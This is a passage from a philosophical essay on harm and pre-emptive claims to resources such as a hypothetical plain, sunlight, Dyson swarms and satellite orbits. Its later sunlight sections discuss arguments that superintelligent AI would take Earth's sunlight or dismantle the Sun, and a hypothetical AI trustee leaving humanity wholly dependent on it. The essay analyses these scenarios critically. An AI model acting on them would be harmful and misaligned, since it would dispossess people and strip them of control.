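The counterfactual account has the opposite weakness, since it may count too many things as harms. In the philosopher Ben Bradley's fuller version of the golf-club case, Batman has already bought the clubs for Robin when the Joker persuades him to keep them. Because Robin would have been happier with the clubs, the counterfactual account seems to imply that Batman harmed Robin, while Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him. The temporal and non-comparative accounts both support Bradley's view, because Robin had no clubs before and being without them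 isn't a bad state.

Hanna defends the counterfactual account by accepting its implication that Batman harms Robin. In Hanna's view, the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit, and he does this only by changing Batman's mind. If the Joker's persuasion is harmful because it prevents the benefit, Batman's change of mind must be harmful too, since it also prevents the benefit. Hanna thinks that the harm is slight and that Batman may have had good enough reasons to keep the clubs. An account of harm doesn't have to specify how much each harm matters morally.

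He also denies that the account turns every gift we don't give into a harm. Suppose Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. If he had not made that decision, he might have forgotten the idea, and Robin would still have no Batmobile.

Justin Klocksiem's reply, which Hanna quotes, is more useful for the case of the plain. Klocksiem says we tend to call an intervention a harm when the better outcome would have happened without it, and we tend to call not intervening a failure to benefit when the better outcome needed an intervention. In version B, the villagers would have reached 40 units by themselves if the trustee's claim hadn't stopped them, so by this test the claim is a harm. If they could never have expanded without an engineer from outside, an engineer who stayed at home would only have failed to benefit them.

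Hanna finds this incomplete, because similar cases can differ depending on why the agent changed course. In Klocksiem's example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. If he keeps it out of selfishness, he was probably never going to give it to Jughead. But if he keeps it because a fashion critic mocked it and he began to worry that Jughead would dislike it, he might well have given it to him had the critic said nothing. The villagers' plans can also be firm or flimsy. A village that has ordered its panels and trained people to install them has a better case than one where someone once proposed expanding.

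Another approach measures harm against what the agent was supposed to do. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) changes the golf case so that Bob has paid for his clubs in advance and Alice, a clerk in the shop, does not hand them over. We expect Alice to hand over the clubs by default, so she harms Bob, while a friend who decides against giving him a present does not. This gives the right answers about golf clubs because we already know who owes what to whom. To apply this to the plain, we would have to know whether the trustee's default was to leave the 30 units alone, which is what the two sides dispute. Hanna also follows Bradley in thinking that harm should not depend on obligations, since a boulder that rolls onto someone harms them as much as one that somebody pushed.

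The golf case is a poor model for version B. Batman owns the clubs, so Robin can get them only through Batman's generosity. The trustee does not own the plain, and the villagers need the trustee only to leave it open. In that respect the trustee is more like the Joker, who steps in from outside and stops a benefit that was already on its way to someone else. That seems more serious than withholding a gift.

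### A gift that comes with a claim

In version C the trustee gives as well as takes, and might say that a village with 25 units instead of 10 has nothing to complain about. Johansson and Risberg offer a case that seems to support this. Batman owns an excellent set of golf clubs and a very good one. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the excellent one. The counterfactual account implies that this generous gift harms Robin, which is absurd. If giving people less than they might have had isn't harmful, perhaps version C isn't either.

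But in version C the trustee both claims the plain and hands over power, and these acts need separate assessments. In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) imagine that Alexandra kicks Brianna fairly hard while singing her a very nice song. The song gives Brianna more pleasure than the kick gives her pain, and Alexandra would have sung it even without kicking her. The kick still harms Brianna. They use the case against Immerman's proposal that I harm you only if I leave you worse off than if I had done nothing to you. Brianna is better off than if Alexandra had done nothing to her, so the proposal wrongly implies that the kick is harmless.

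If we judge the claim and the gift in version C separately, the villagers lose 30 units a year from the claim, starting in year 20, and gain 15 units a year from the gift throughout. The gift reduces their total loss without making the claim harmless. It might still be adequate compensation, depending on the sums and on whether the villagers agreed to the exchange.

### A rival who would have taken it anyway

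The rival who was a day behind the trustee is a problem for the counterfactual account. If the rival would have claimed the same 90 units, the villagers would have had only 10 either way, so on this account the trustee's claim does them no harm.

Philosophers call this pre-emption. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack seems harmful, although it left him no worse off than he would otherwise have been. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) traces the problem to how we often identify a cause, by asking whether the effect would have happened without it. This test fails when something else would have produced the same effect. The paper recommends using an explicit causal model, with death by heart attack and death by cannonball as separate possibilities. Such a model can identify the heart attack as the cause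 of death even though Batman was about to die anyway. On the plain, it would identify the trustee as the one who shut the villagers out. According to the paper, a model doesn't by itself settle whether there was harm, but it makes the disagreement explicit.

Hanna distinguishes *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in one respect, from overall harm. A surgeon who cuts a patient open to save her life harms her *pro tanto* but not overall. Hanna thinks Batman's heart attack was *pro tanto* harmful, partly because it belongs to a group of events that together deprived him of his future, but not harmful overall unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have. By his reasoning, the trustee's claim would harm the villagers *pro tanto* but not overall.

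Derek Parfit and Neil Feit hold that several events together harm a person if that person would have been better off had none of them happened, as long as the group includes no more events than necessary. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects with an example in which two reviewers reject his paper and either rejection would have been enough to block it. He would have been better off if neither had rejected it. But if they had not *both* rejected it, one of them still would have, so the pair of rejections makes no more difference than each does alone. Petersson concludes that the pair is harmless and that we may have grounds other than harm for holding people responsible.

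If he is right, two claimants could deprive the villagers of 30 units a year without harming them, either individually or jointly. Each would only need to be ready to act if the other did not. That seems a good reason not to let the trustee's responsibility depend on the word "harm".

Immerman accepts something close to this result. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, he imagines two gangsters ordered to kill the same politician, each knowing that the other will do it if he doesn't. His account implies that the one who fires does not harm the politician. He defends this by comparing it with a rescue in which I dislocate a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the path of a drunk driver. I haven't harmed her overall, because she would otherwise have died. He argues that if what would have happened anyway matters in the rescue, it is hard to see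 why it shouldn't matter in the murder.

The comparison suggests that a rival's plans help the trustee's case if the rival was about to carry out version A and the trustee claimed the plain to stop this, leaving the villagers their 10 units. The trustee then resembles the rescuer. A trustee who simply takes what the rival would have taken does not, because this rescues nobody.

Even a rescuer's excuse covers only the act of claiming. A murderer can't give the victim's life back, but the trustee still has the plain in year 20 and can return 30 units a year to the villagers. The rival's plans twenty years earlier might explain why the trustee had to act fast, but not why the trustee should keep the power once the villagers need it. If the rival is still waiting, the trustee can transfer the title to the villagers instead of abandoning it.

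### Counting the loss over time

If the date of expansion is known, a simple running total shows the villagers' early surplus in version C covering the later shortfall until year 40. That total counts a unit in year 1 the same as a unit in year 39, but power that arrives early can be put to productive use. If the villagers save the entire surplus and it grows at 2% a year, it covers the shortfall until about year 54. At more than about 3.5% a year, it covers the shortfall for ever. Few villages would save everything for twenty years, though, and those that spent the surplus as it came would have nothing left to cover the shortfall.

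The date is unlikely to be known in advance. Suppose instead that the villagers would expand at a constant rate of 5% a year, so that in any year before they expand, their chance of doing so is just under 5%. The average wait is still 20 years. The chance that they would have expanded by year *t* is 1 − e^(−0.05*t*), which for year 20 is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. They lose 30 units that year if they would have expanded by then and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is 63% of 30, or about 19 units.

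| Year | Chance the villagers would have expanded by then | Expected loss that year, version B | Expected gain or loss that year, version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 6.6 units | 8.4 gained |
| 10 | 39% | 11.8 units | 3.2 gained |
| 20 | 63% | 19.0 units | 4.0 lost |
| 40 | 86% | 25.9 units | 10.9 lost |
| 60 | 95% | 28.5 units | 13.5 lost |

Uncertainty makes version C a worse deal. The expected yearly balance turns negative around year 14, and the expected running total reaches zero around year 32 instead of year 40.

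It also undermines the result for expiring titles. If the trustee's title to the 30 units ends in year 20, the villagers still lose about 221 units on average before then, because they might have expanded in year 3 or year 12. The possibility that they would have waited until year 50 doesn't offset this loss, because they gain nothing from getting the plain back before they are ready to use it. A ten-year title would reduce the expected loss to about 64 units. No title of any length brings it to zero, so a trustee who wanted to leave the villagers no worse off on average would also have to compensate them. The trustee could give them each year's expected loss, rising from about 1.5 units in year 1 to 19 in year 20.

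Such payments would match the villagers' expected loss, but not their actual loss. In year 20 the villagers are missing either 30 units or none. If they would have expanded early, 19 units is too little, and if they would never have expanded, it is a windfall.

### When the claimant changes what people would have done

There may be no fact about which of these is true. In *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* (2022), Pitcovski and Peet describe a driver, Ruth, who plans to toss a coin to choose a road at the next junction but dies before she gets there. One road probably leads to treasure and the other to a gang that would enslave her. On the counterfactual account, it is indeterminate whether her death harmed her, because nothing settles how the coin would have landed. They find that tolerable in a case like Ruth's, but argue that if physics is governed by chance, the same indeterminacy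 spreads to nearly every event. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh goes further and argues that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off.

If so, the trustee's claim in version B may be best described as taking away the villagers' chance of using those 30 units. Just before the claim, they had a 63% chance of using them by year 20, and afterwards they had none. We can estimate that chance and its value without knowing when the villagers would have expanded, or even assuming that question has an answer.

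It is hard to estimate what the villagers would have done by themselves, because the trustee's arrival changes their behaviour. Nozick noticed the same problem with patents. The villagers might study the trustee's collectors and be ready to expand years sooner. They might also drop their plans, since there is no point in designing panels for ground they can't enter. In version C they have a further reason to drop them, because 15 free units a year remove most of the pressure to expand. The trustee could then cite their inactivity as proof that they would never have used the plain.

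The expected loss is sensitive to whether the rate of expansion includes the trustee's influence on the villagers. If the trustee's presence cut the rate from 5% to 1% a year, using the lower rate would give an 18% chance of expansion by year 20 and an expected loss that year of 5.4 units. If the villagers learned from the trustee and the rate doubled to 10%, the chance would be 86% and the expected loss 25.9 units. Using the lower rate would reward the trustee for discouraging the villagers. Using the higher rate would attribute a larger loss to the trustee because of knowledge the villagers would not otherwise have had, which seems unfair if they got it for nothing.

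Nozick's rule for patents would use the original 5%, since he asks how long discovery would have taken "in the absence of knowledge of the invention". To find that rate, an assessor could look at similar villages that no trustee had reached, or at the villagers' own growth and spending before anyone heard of the claim. Plans made before the trustee arrived are better evidence than later ones, which the villagers have a reason to exaggerate. But no villages will be left for comparison if trustees claim plains everywhere, and news of the first few claims may change how the remaining villages behave. It is therefore best to estimate what people would have done with a resource before anyone claims it, but the claimant decides when to claim and has little reason to wait for the estimate.

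## Sunlight: from a neighbour's shadow to collectors around the Sun

When a new building shades an older one, judges ask how long the older building has received the light, or what its owner was using the light for. They have mostly avoided estimating what anyone would have done decades later.

### Ancient lights

Nobody in England has a general right to light, but a building can acquire one. This usually takes 20 years, according to *Rights to Light* (2014), a report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. If light has crossed a neighbour's land to a window for that long without interruption, and the neighbour never agreed to it in writing, the window's owner can usually go to court to protect it. This doctrine, called "ancient lights", protects only enough light for the room behind the window, so the neighbour may still take the surplus.

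Critics say that the rule gives window owners something for nothing and punishes neighbours who were generous enough to leave their land open or didn't know the law. The Law Commission found these objections strong enough to propose in 2013 that no new rights should arise this way. Only about a third of respondents agreed, and the Commission dropped the idea. One argument for keeping the rule is that it brings people's legal rights into line with how they live. This is close to Waldron's reason for respecting existing arrangements, except that here the arrangement must first last 20 years.

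During those 20 years the neighbour can defeat the claim by putting up a wall. Since 1959 the neighbour has been able to use a notice instead, which the law treats as a wall that stands for a year. Parliament introduced these notices partly for the owners of bombed sites, who couldn't always rebuild immediately and didn't want the people next door to gain rights to light across the empty land. A notice therefore protects a use that hasn't begun, but only for someone who already owns the land.

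The Commission also considered solar panels and decided against protecting them. The existing right concerns light in rooms, and panel owners wanted protection from the day of installation rather than 20 years later. The Commission thought this would create a "wholly novel right over another's land" before the other owner had a chance to prevent it. In England, the villagers would have no right to light for their panels, however long the panels had been running.

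### The hotel pool and the solar house

American courts at first followed the English doctrine, but every state that later considered it rejected it as unsuited to a developing country. The best-known case is a dispute between two luxury hotels in Miami Beach. The Fontainebleau began a 14-storey extension 20 feet from its boundary with the Eden Roc. The tower would shade the Eden Roc's pool, cabanas and sunbathing areas from about two o'clock on winter afternoons. A trial judge halted construction, ruling that nobody may use their property to injure another. He had heard some evidence that the Fontainebleau was acting out of spite, but thought it too weak to justify the order on its own.

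In *Fountainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc* (1959), the Florida District Court of Appeal lifted the order. It held that owners need only avoid injuring their neighbours' "lawful rights", and that the Eden Roc had no right to light from across its neighbour's land. If a building serves a useful purpose, the neighbours have no claim, even if it blocks their light and the owner built it partly out of spite. The court said the city could change its zoning rules if the public wanted fewer shadows. Like the Texas judges who ruled against East after the railway emptied his well, the Florida judges accepted that there was a loss but denied that it was a legal wrong.

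Glenn Prah's house in Muskego, Wisconsin, had solar collectors on its roof that supplied heat and hot water. Richard Maretti then bought the lot immediately to the south and planned a house that would shade them. Prah asked him to build it several feet further away. They could not agree, Maretti started building, and Prah sued. The trial judge ruled for Maretti without a full trial, noting that his house conformed to the local rules and that Prah could have avoided the problem by planning better.

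In *Prah v. Maretti*, Abrahamson (1982) held for the Wisconsin Supreme Court's majority that shading a solar collector could be a private nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with someone's use and enjoyment of their land. The court sent the case back. Earlier judges had given three reasons for refusing to protect sunlight, and she thought all of them were obsolete. They had wanted owners to be free to build whatever they liked if they did no physical damage, but governments now regulated land much more. They had valued sunlight only for pleasure or as lighting, which lamps could provide, but Prah was using it for energy. They had also wanted towns to grow fast, which mattered less by the 1980s.

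Prah still had to win at trial, where the court would consider how badly the shade would affect him, what else he could do about it and what moving the house would cost Maretti. The ruling left open his other argument, that he had priority because he used the sunlight first, as under the western states' rule for water.

In both cases, new construction on one owner's land would block light that a neighbour was already using. The Florida judges asked whether the shaded owner had a right to the light, but the Wisconsin judges, mainly because sunlight had become a source of power, asked whether blocking it was reasonable. The later decision did not overrule the earlier one, because they come from different states. The Eden Roc might have lost in Wisconsin too, if a court there had weighed a few hours of winter shade against a tower on which the Fontainebleau had already spent several million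 dollars.

Weighing uses in this way could hurt the villagers on the plain. If a claim to sunlight deserves more protection when the claimant can do more with it, digital minds that get 120 times as much life from each unit will often have the better case. This would be true even if they arrived later, unless a court gave the earlier user some priority.

Wisconsin's legislators did give priority to earlier users. A statute that took effect two months before the decision let towns issue permits that protected "proposed" collectors as well as working ones. Applicants had to notify the neighbours, who could defeat the application by showing firm plans, such as having spent at least $500 designing a building that would block the light. A later statute, published by the Wisconsin Legislature, makes a structure a private nuisance if it interferes with a solar energy system that was already installed,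 and does not mention weighing the two uses. A related section, reprinted in UW Extension's *Solar and Wind Access Statutes* (2012), exempts obstructions that were there, or had a building permit, before the collector.

Under a permit scheme like Wisconsin's, the villagers could apply today to protect the panels they intend to install in year 20, and a trustee who arrived later would have to build around them. But a trustee who was already there could block the permit by spending $500 on drawings, so the scheme protects future use mainly against people who have made no plans.

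Justice William Callow, who dissented from Abrahamson's opinion, thought shade could not be a nuisance. A nuisance has to be an "invasion", and he took that to mean something that enters, such as smoke, dust, floodwater or excessive light. Otherwise every new building would invade its neighbours by changing their view. He also considered solar heating an unusually sensitive use, like a drive-in cinema that a neighbour's lights would spoil. Prah, he pointed out, could have bought the empty lot himself.

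### How much sunlight there is

The plain's 100 units are small compared with the Sun's total output, which Kennewell and McDonald, in *The Solar Constant*, put at about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts. This power spreads evenly in all directions, so at Earth's distance *d* (about 150 million kilometres) it covers a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r* (about 6,370 kilometres), blocks a disc of area π*r*². Its share is therefore *r*²/4*d*², about 4.5 parts in 10 billion, or 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts.

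Humanity used 583.9 exajoules of energy in 2019, an average of 1.85 × 10¹³ watts, according to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021). Earth receives about 9,500 times that much power in sunlight, and the Sun emits about 21 trillion times as much. Nearly all of the Sun's output goes into space unused.

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson popularised the idea of surrounding a star with collectors. A solid shell would be unstable, so most writers now imagine a swarm of separate satellites. Such a swarm could power a vast number of digital minds, but its effect on humans would depend on where the collectors were and how long they stayed there. We can distinguish four versions, although a real swarm could combine several.

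| Version | What the collectors do | Who loses, and when | Kind of taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | Block light on its way to Earth | Everyone on Earth, now | Physical interference |
| Heat | Leave Earth's light alone but warm the planet | Everyone on Earth, now | Physical interference |
| Spare light | Take light that misses Earth, while nobody else could use it | Nobody | Neither |
| Future light | Go on taking that light after humans would have begun to use it | Humans who would have used it, perhaps centuries from now | Pre-emptive claim only |

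### Darkening or warming the Earth

Shading the Earth is version A of the plain on a planetary scale, because every farm and forest already depends on sunlight. Collectors that blocked 1% of the sunlight headed for Earth would intercept about 95 times as much power as humanity uses.

Counting the watts that reach Earth can also hide the damage. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) points out that collectors that use their energy on the spot, for instance for computing, must eventually radiate it away as heat. A complete shell inside Earth's orbit would therefore give off about as much power as it absorbed, but as infrared radiation. Earth might still receive nearly as many watts as before, but its crops would die without visible light.

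Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but they would surround the planet with a ring or shell of warm machinery. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates the effect on Earth's climate. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete sphere large enough for solar cells to work efficiently would warm Earth by 140 degrees Celsius. A partial swarm, a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth, could capture 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3 degrees. Peters told pv magazine that this increase is similar to the current course of global warming. The swarm would yield about 840 billion times the power humanity uses now.

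Under Callow's test, heat is an invasion because something from the collectors enters Earth's atmosphere, but shade is not. He would therefore have to condemn a swarm that warmed the planet by one degree and excuse one that left it dark. The test is plainly wrong on a planetary scale, though it may work reasonably well for neighbours, since a house can shade only a small area and the people living there can usually cope.

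Barry and Øverland's account has a milder form of the same problem. If the swarm warms the Earth, its builders do harm, because an unbroken physical process leads from the swarm to the warming. If they block the light instead, they only enable harm, because they interrupt a process that was keeping people alive. On Woollard's account, the builders do harm in both cases, because everyone on Earth is using the sunlight, just as Jones was using the air in his room.

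### Light that would have missed Earth

Light that passes Earth today never comes back, so collecting it before others can takes nothing from them. A swarm of collectors doesn't reduce the Sun's output, just as Locke's man drinking from a river leaves it as full as before. If the swarm's owners make room once others are ready to collect light, nobody loses any they could have used.

If the owners refuse to make room, light that is spare now will eventually be light that people would have used. How soon that happens depends on how fast human energy use grows. At 2% a year, it would take about 460 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth and about 1,550 years to equal the Sun's entire output. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they ignore conversion losses. People would also start collecting sunlight in space long before they had covered the whole Earth with panels.

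Because growth compounds, even a very large claim would take a long time to hold anyone back. If someone permanently took 4% of the Sun's power, humans would run short only about two years earlier than they would have anyway. If someone took 99%, the rest would still be enough for humans for the first 1,300 years. On the plain, by comparison, the villagers notice a 90% claim after 20 years.

That seems to make pre-emptive claims to sunlight nearly harmless, but it depends on the growth rate. If human energy use grew by 20% a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 170 years, and a claim to 99% of that output would start to limit humans after about 140. Growth that fast would probably require advanced AI, perhaps including the digital minds that want the light. A trustee could argue that without those minds, human energy use would have grown at 2% and humans would have missed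 nothing for centuries. Nozick raised the same question about patents when he asked whether to credit people with progress they owe to the person whose claim is in dispute.

It also matters who controls the places where others could collect sunlight. The partial swarm that Peters describes would cover 22% of a sphere around the Sun. If its owner claims only the light its panels catch, humans can put up their own panels, and the arrangement resembles the rule of capture for groundwater. If the owner claims the whole sphere but leaves most of it empty, humans gain a duty to keep out and get nothing in return. A title that expired could end this duty before anyone needed the light.

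### Cheap to spare

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (September 2024), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because they would lose little by doing so. He was replying to people who thought Earth would be safe because the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no need for Earth's resources. Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a hole in a shell of collectors around the Sun, so that daylight still reached Earth, would reduce a superintelligence's income by 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which Arnault could easily afford to send you but wouldn't necessarily send.

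Yudkowsky argues that humans could buy sunlight from a superintelligence only if they offered it something worth more to it than what it could make with the same light, and he sees no reason to expect this. An economic theorem shows that both sides can gain from trade, but one side might still gain more by taking the other's land, and he gives the European settlement of America as an example. He also expects companies to build AI systems that pursue their goals relentlessly, because those systems solve harder problems and earn more money. He concludes that Earth will keep its sunlight only if a superintelligence cares about something that needs that light.

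This is a prediction about what an indifferent agent would do. Whether the agent would owe Earth the light is another matter, and the comparison with Arnault is misleading if we use it to answer that. Arnault's money is his, so if he keeps it he has only failed to benefit you. People, crops and forests are already using Earth's light, so a superintelligence that closed the shell would be more like a billionaire who takes $77 from you. (Yudkowsky doesn't need the comparison to be accurate in this respect, since he is arguing only about motives.)

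If closing the shell does harm, its builders owe humans the light even when they must give up a lot to spare it. If closing it merely allows harm, how little they would give up matters more, because most people think we should save a life when we would lose almost nothing by doing so. Sparing the light here takes less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so both views seem to require leaving the hole.

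A utilitarian might object that the trustee would give up a huge number of digital lives by leaving Earth its sunlight, even though that sunlight is a negligible fraction of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. If that power supported 120 digital lives, as in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the sunlight that reaches Earth could support about 2 × 10¹⁷, or roughly 26 million for every human now alive. Even if the collectors wasted 99% of the light, it could support 260,000 for each human.

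Such a trustee could also keep every human alive without daylight. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together run on 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the solar power that reaches Earth. The trustee could close the shell, supply that much power as food and heat from elsewhere, and use the rest. Most other life on the surface would die, and everyone would depend on the trustee for each meal. On these figures total well-being would go up, so if closing the shell is wrong, it is because it takes away sunlight that people already use and the independence it gives them.

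### Dismantling the Sun

A swarm of collectors leaves the Sun intact. *On Eating the Sun*, a January 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, predicted that advanced AI would go further and turn at least half of the Sun's mass into computers and other machines within 10,000 years. Its argument is that building computers takes far more energy, in the form of matter, than running them, and the Sun contains almost all the matter within four light years. If several groups were competing, each would have a strong incentive to use the Sun's matter first. A single coordinated group might be more careful, but the post predicted that it would also convert the Sun, since it could turn the machines into something else later.

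Taking the Sun's matter leaves less for everyone afterwards, unlike collecting today's sunlight, which leaves tomorrow's for others. Someone in the discussion replied that an environmentalist should want to dismantle the Sun as soon as possible, because a burning star uses itself up and nobody can get that energy back. Locke's rule against waste seems to support this reply.

Another commenter objected strongly to how casually people were discussing the idea. The commenter expected that many people, probably the vast majority, would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and have children there, and that some of those children would want the same. The commenter doubted that all such communities would die out within 10,000 years, and so thought that anyone who dismantled the Sun would have to force these people out or kill them. The commenter suggested building a swarm too thin to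 notice from Earth, using it to send probes to other stars, and getting matter from those stars instead. The commenter guessed that this would delay expansion by a few years at most.

The objection is strongest if dismantling the Sun would end life on Earth. It is weaker if the builders first hung a lamp in the sky that gave the same light and warmth for as long as the Sun would have. Farmers need light, but it need not come from a particular star, so in Angell's terms their claim is to something replaceable, and the lamp would satisfy it if nobody could switch it off. Some people would still object. One participant wanted future children on distant worlds to be able to find humanity's home star, which no lamp could make possible. But this wish resembles the interest in Mono Lake's scenery, which is a consideration to weigh rather than a right.

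### Who may decide

People already disagree about who may change the amount of sunlight that reaches Earth. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet, mainly by reflecting more sunlight into space, and *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) argues that communities around the world deserve inclusive and accountable oversight even of the research. That reasoning extends easily to a swarm of collectors that shades or warms Earth, since everyone alive would feel the effects. The case for giving everyone a say over light that misses Earth is weaker, because at present no one would notice if it were gone.

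*Splitting the Sun Equally*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, considers giving everyone a legal right to the proceeds of a fraction of the Sun. In the far future, most economic activity might run on spacecraft around the Sun, and humans might find it hard to earn a living there. A state-like body could pay them an income from the Sun's energy, as Alaska pays its residents from oil. The post acknowledges that this may require a single government for all of humanity. It also warns that early legal obstacles would be counterproductive. If one company collected 1% or even 10% of the unused sunlight, everybody would benefit, because whatever it sold would become very cheap.

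That is a good reason not to charge the first collectors, but it does little to justify delaying the decision. If lawmakers wait until sunlight is scarce, many digital minds may already depend on it, and payments to humans would then use resources those minds need to keep running. Lawmakers could avoid this by announcing early that collectors will owe nothing until they together take, say, 10% of the Sun's output, and a fixed share of the proceeds after that. The first company would lose nothing, and later owners would know the terms in advance, as they would with an expiring title.

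If the Sun's output were divided equally among the roughly 8 billion people alive today, each would get about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if digital minds have interests that matter in the same way, it is hard to see why they should get no share. Because they can copy themselves, equal shares for every mind would give the most to whoever made the most copies. Basing each group's share on the number of members it had on a certain date would prevent this, but minds created later would depend on what the others gave them. Even without such a limit, humans might do well by present standards. If there were a thousand digital minds for every human, humans would together get about 0.1% of the Sun's output, still some two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

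## Orbits, lunar ground and asteroids: first-come rules and common heritage

Governments have been dividing orbits and radio frequencies since the 1960s through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In the ITU's constitution, member states describe both as "limited natural resources" to which all countries should have equitable access.

### Filing for an orbit

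A company that wants to operate a satellite asks its government to file a plan with the ITU, giving the orbit and the frequencies. Other governments can object if the signals would interfere with their own satellites, and the later filer has to adjust to the earlier one. Once the governments settle any conflicts, the ITU enters the frequencies in a master register, and later operators must not interfere with them. The system resembles prior appropriation of water, except that priority dates from the filing instead of the first use.

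Filing is mostly paperwork, so governments often file for far more satellites than anyone will build. Engineers call the unbuilt ones "paper satellites". Around 1990 Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people, filed for 16 places in geostationary orbit, a ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator where a satellite stays above one spot on the Earth. After other countries protested, Tonga kept a handful of places and rented some of them to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for 327,320 satellites in lower orbits. Andrew Falle and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2023, counted filings since 2017 for more than a million satellites, at a time when fewer than 10,000 were working.

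To discourage this, the ITU cancels a filing if no satellite is using the frequencies within seven years. A single satellite used to be enough to keep the filing for a whole constellation, so in 2019 governments added more deadlines for constellations in the busiest frequency bands. Operators must now launch 10% of their satellites within nine years of filing, half within twelve and all of them within fourteen. If they fall behind, the ITU scales down their entry in the register.

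An ITU filing is therefore a claim made in advance that expires if nobody uses it. Such deadlines prevent hoarding, but they also penalise people who are too poor to build quickly. On the plain, this rule would stop the trustee from claiming 90 units and leaving the ground empty, but it would also defeat the villagers' claim. If they filed today for the 30 units they will want in year 20, they would need a collector running by year 7 and all of them by year 14.

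Eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia, made a similar complaint in the Bogotá Declaration of December 1976. Geostationary satellites that use the same frequencies usually have to sit about two degrees apart, which leaves room for about 180 of them. The eight countries feared that rich countries would fill the orbit before poorer ones could afford to launch anything. They claimed the stretches of the orbit above their territory and declared that anyone who wanted to put a satellite there needed their permission.

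The major space powers rejected this claim. The declaration's main argument for ownership was that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity, but that gravity comes from the whole planet, so the argument gives Colombia no better claim than Canada. Governments partly accepted the complaint about latecomers, which doesn't depend on that argument. In 1988 they reserved at least one geostationary position for every country in certain frequency bands, and a country can leave its position empty for decades without losing it. Low orbits, where companies now launch most satellites, have no such reserve.

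### A million data centres

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres for AI systems. SpaceX wants these orbits because some of them are in sunlight almost all the time, and digital minds could want them for the same reason. The application is not evidence that any of the AI systems would be digital minds.

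The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) summarises the application, which covered altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometres. Some of the satellites would be in sun-synchronous orbits, which pass over each place at the same local time every day. Satellites in these orbits can follow the line between day and night and hardly ever enter the Earth's shadow. SpaceX described the project as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness "the Sun's full power". It also asked the FCC to waive the usual deployment deadlines and the bond that operators normally post as security for meeting them.

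The FCC received nearly 1,500 comments. It approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026, with conditions that CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* summarises. The satellites must stay between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. SpaceX must have one working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These deadlines fall at the same intervals as the ITU's. The FCC gave SpaceX twelve years to launch half of its satellites, but had given Amazon only six for its satellite internet network.

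The satellites would communicate mainly by laser, with radio only as a backup. The ITU's rules cover radio but not lasers, so the main international system for sharing orbits hardly constrains a constellation like this. The FCC's powers also centre on radio. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency ruled effects on astronomy and the environment outside its jurisdiction.

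### What present users lose

Astronomers already use the dark sky and have built observatories in remote deserts to do so. The European Southern Observatory's *Beyond the limit* (2026) describes simulations of the planned constellations by its astronomer Olivier Hainaut. Two hours into the night, SpaceX's satellites would leave dozens of trails across each image from the observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile, spoiling up to 28% of the field of view. If the satellites were slightly brighter than planned, the Rubin Observatory, which has a more sensitive type of camera, could lose most of its images for several hours a night.

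SpaceX aims to keep the satellites too faint for the naked eye, and Hainaut acknowledges in *The growing number of satellites in orbit could soon make telescopes obsolete* that the company has designed them to look dim from the ground. But the 28% figure was already calculated on the assumption that the design succeeds. Astronomers would lose something they already use, as in version A of the plain, though only part of it. Justice Callow thought that shade could not be a nuisance because nothing enters the neighbour's land, but even he might have had to side with the astronomers, since the satellites send unwanted light into their telescopes.

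No regulator had to weigh that loss against the value of the data centres. The American Astronomical Society, which Smith quotes, asked the FCC to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. A rule that protects present users does little for them if the only body that grants permission may not consider their use.

Satellite operators face a different loss, since they have to avoid whatever else is in orbit. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) responds that the company operates more than 10,000 satellites, shares their positions about once an hour, and has only one dead satellite in orbit. At that rate, a million satellites would include about a hundred dead ones, while a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000. Operators can move a working satellite when someone else needs the orbit, but they can't move a dead one. The air at 1,000 kilometres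 is so thin that a dead satellite can stay up for centuries, so most of the people at risk from it have not yet been born.

### What later entrants lose

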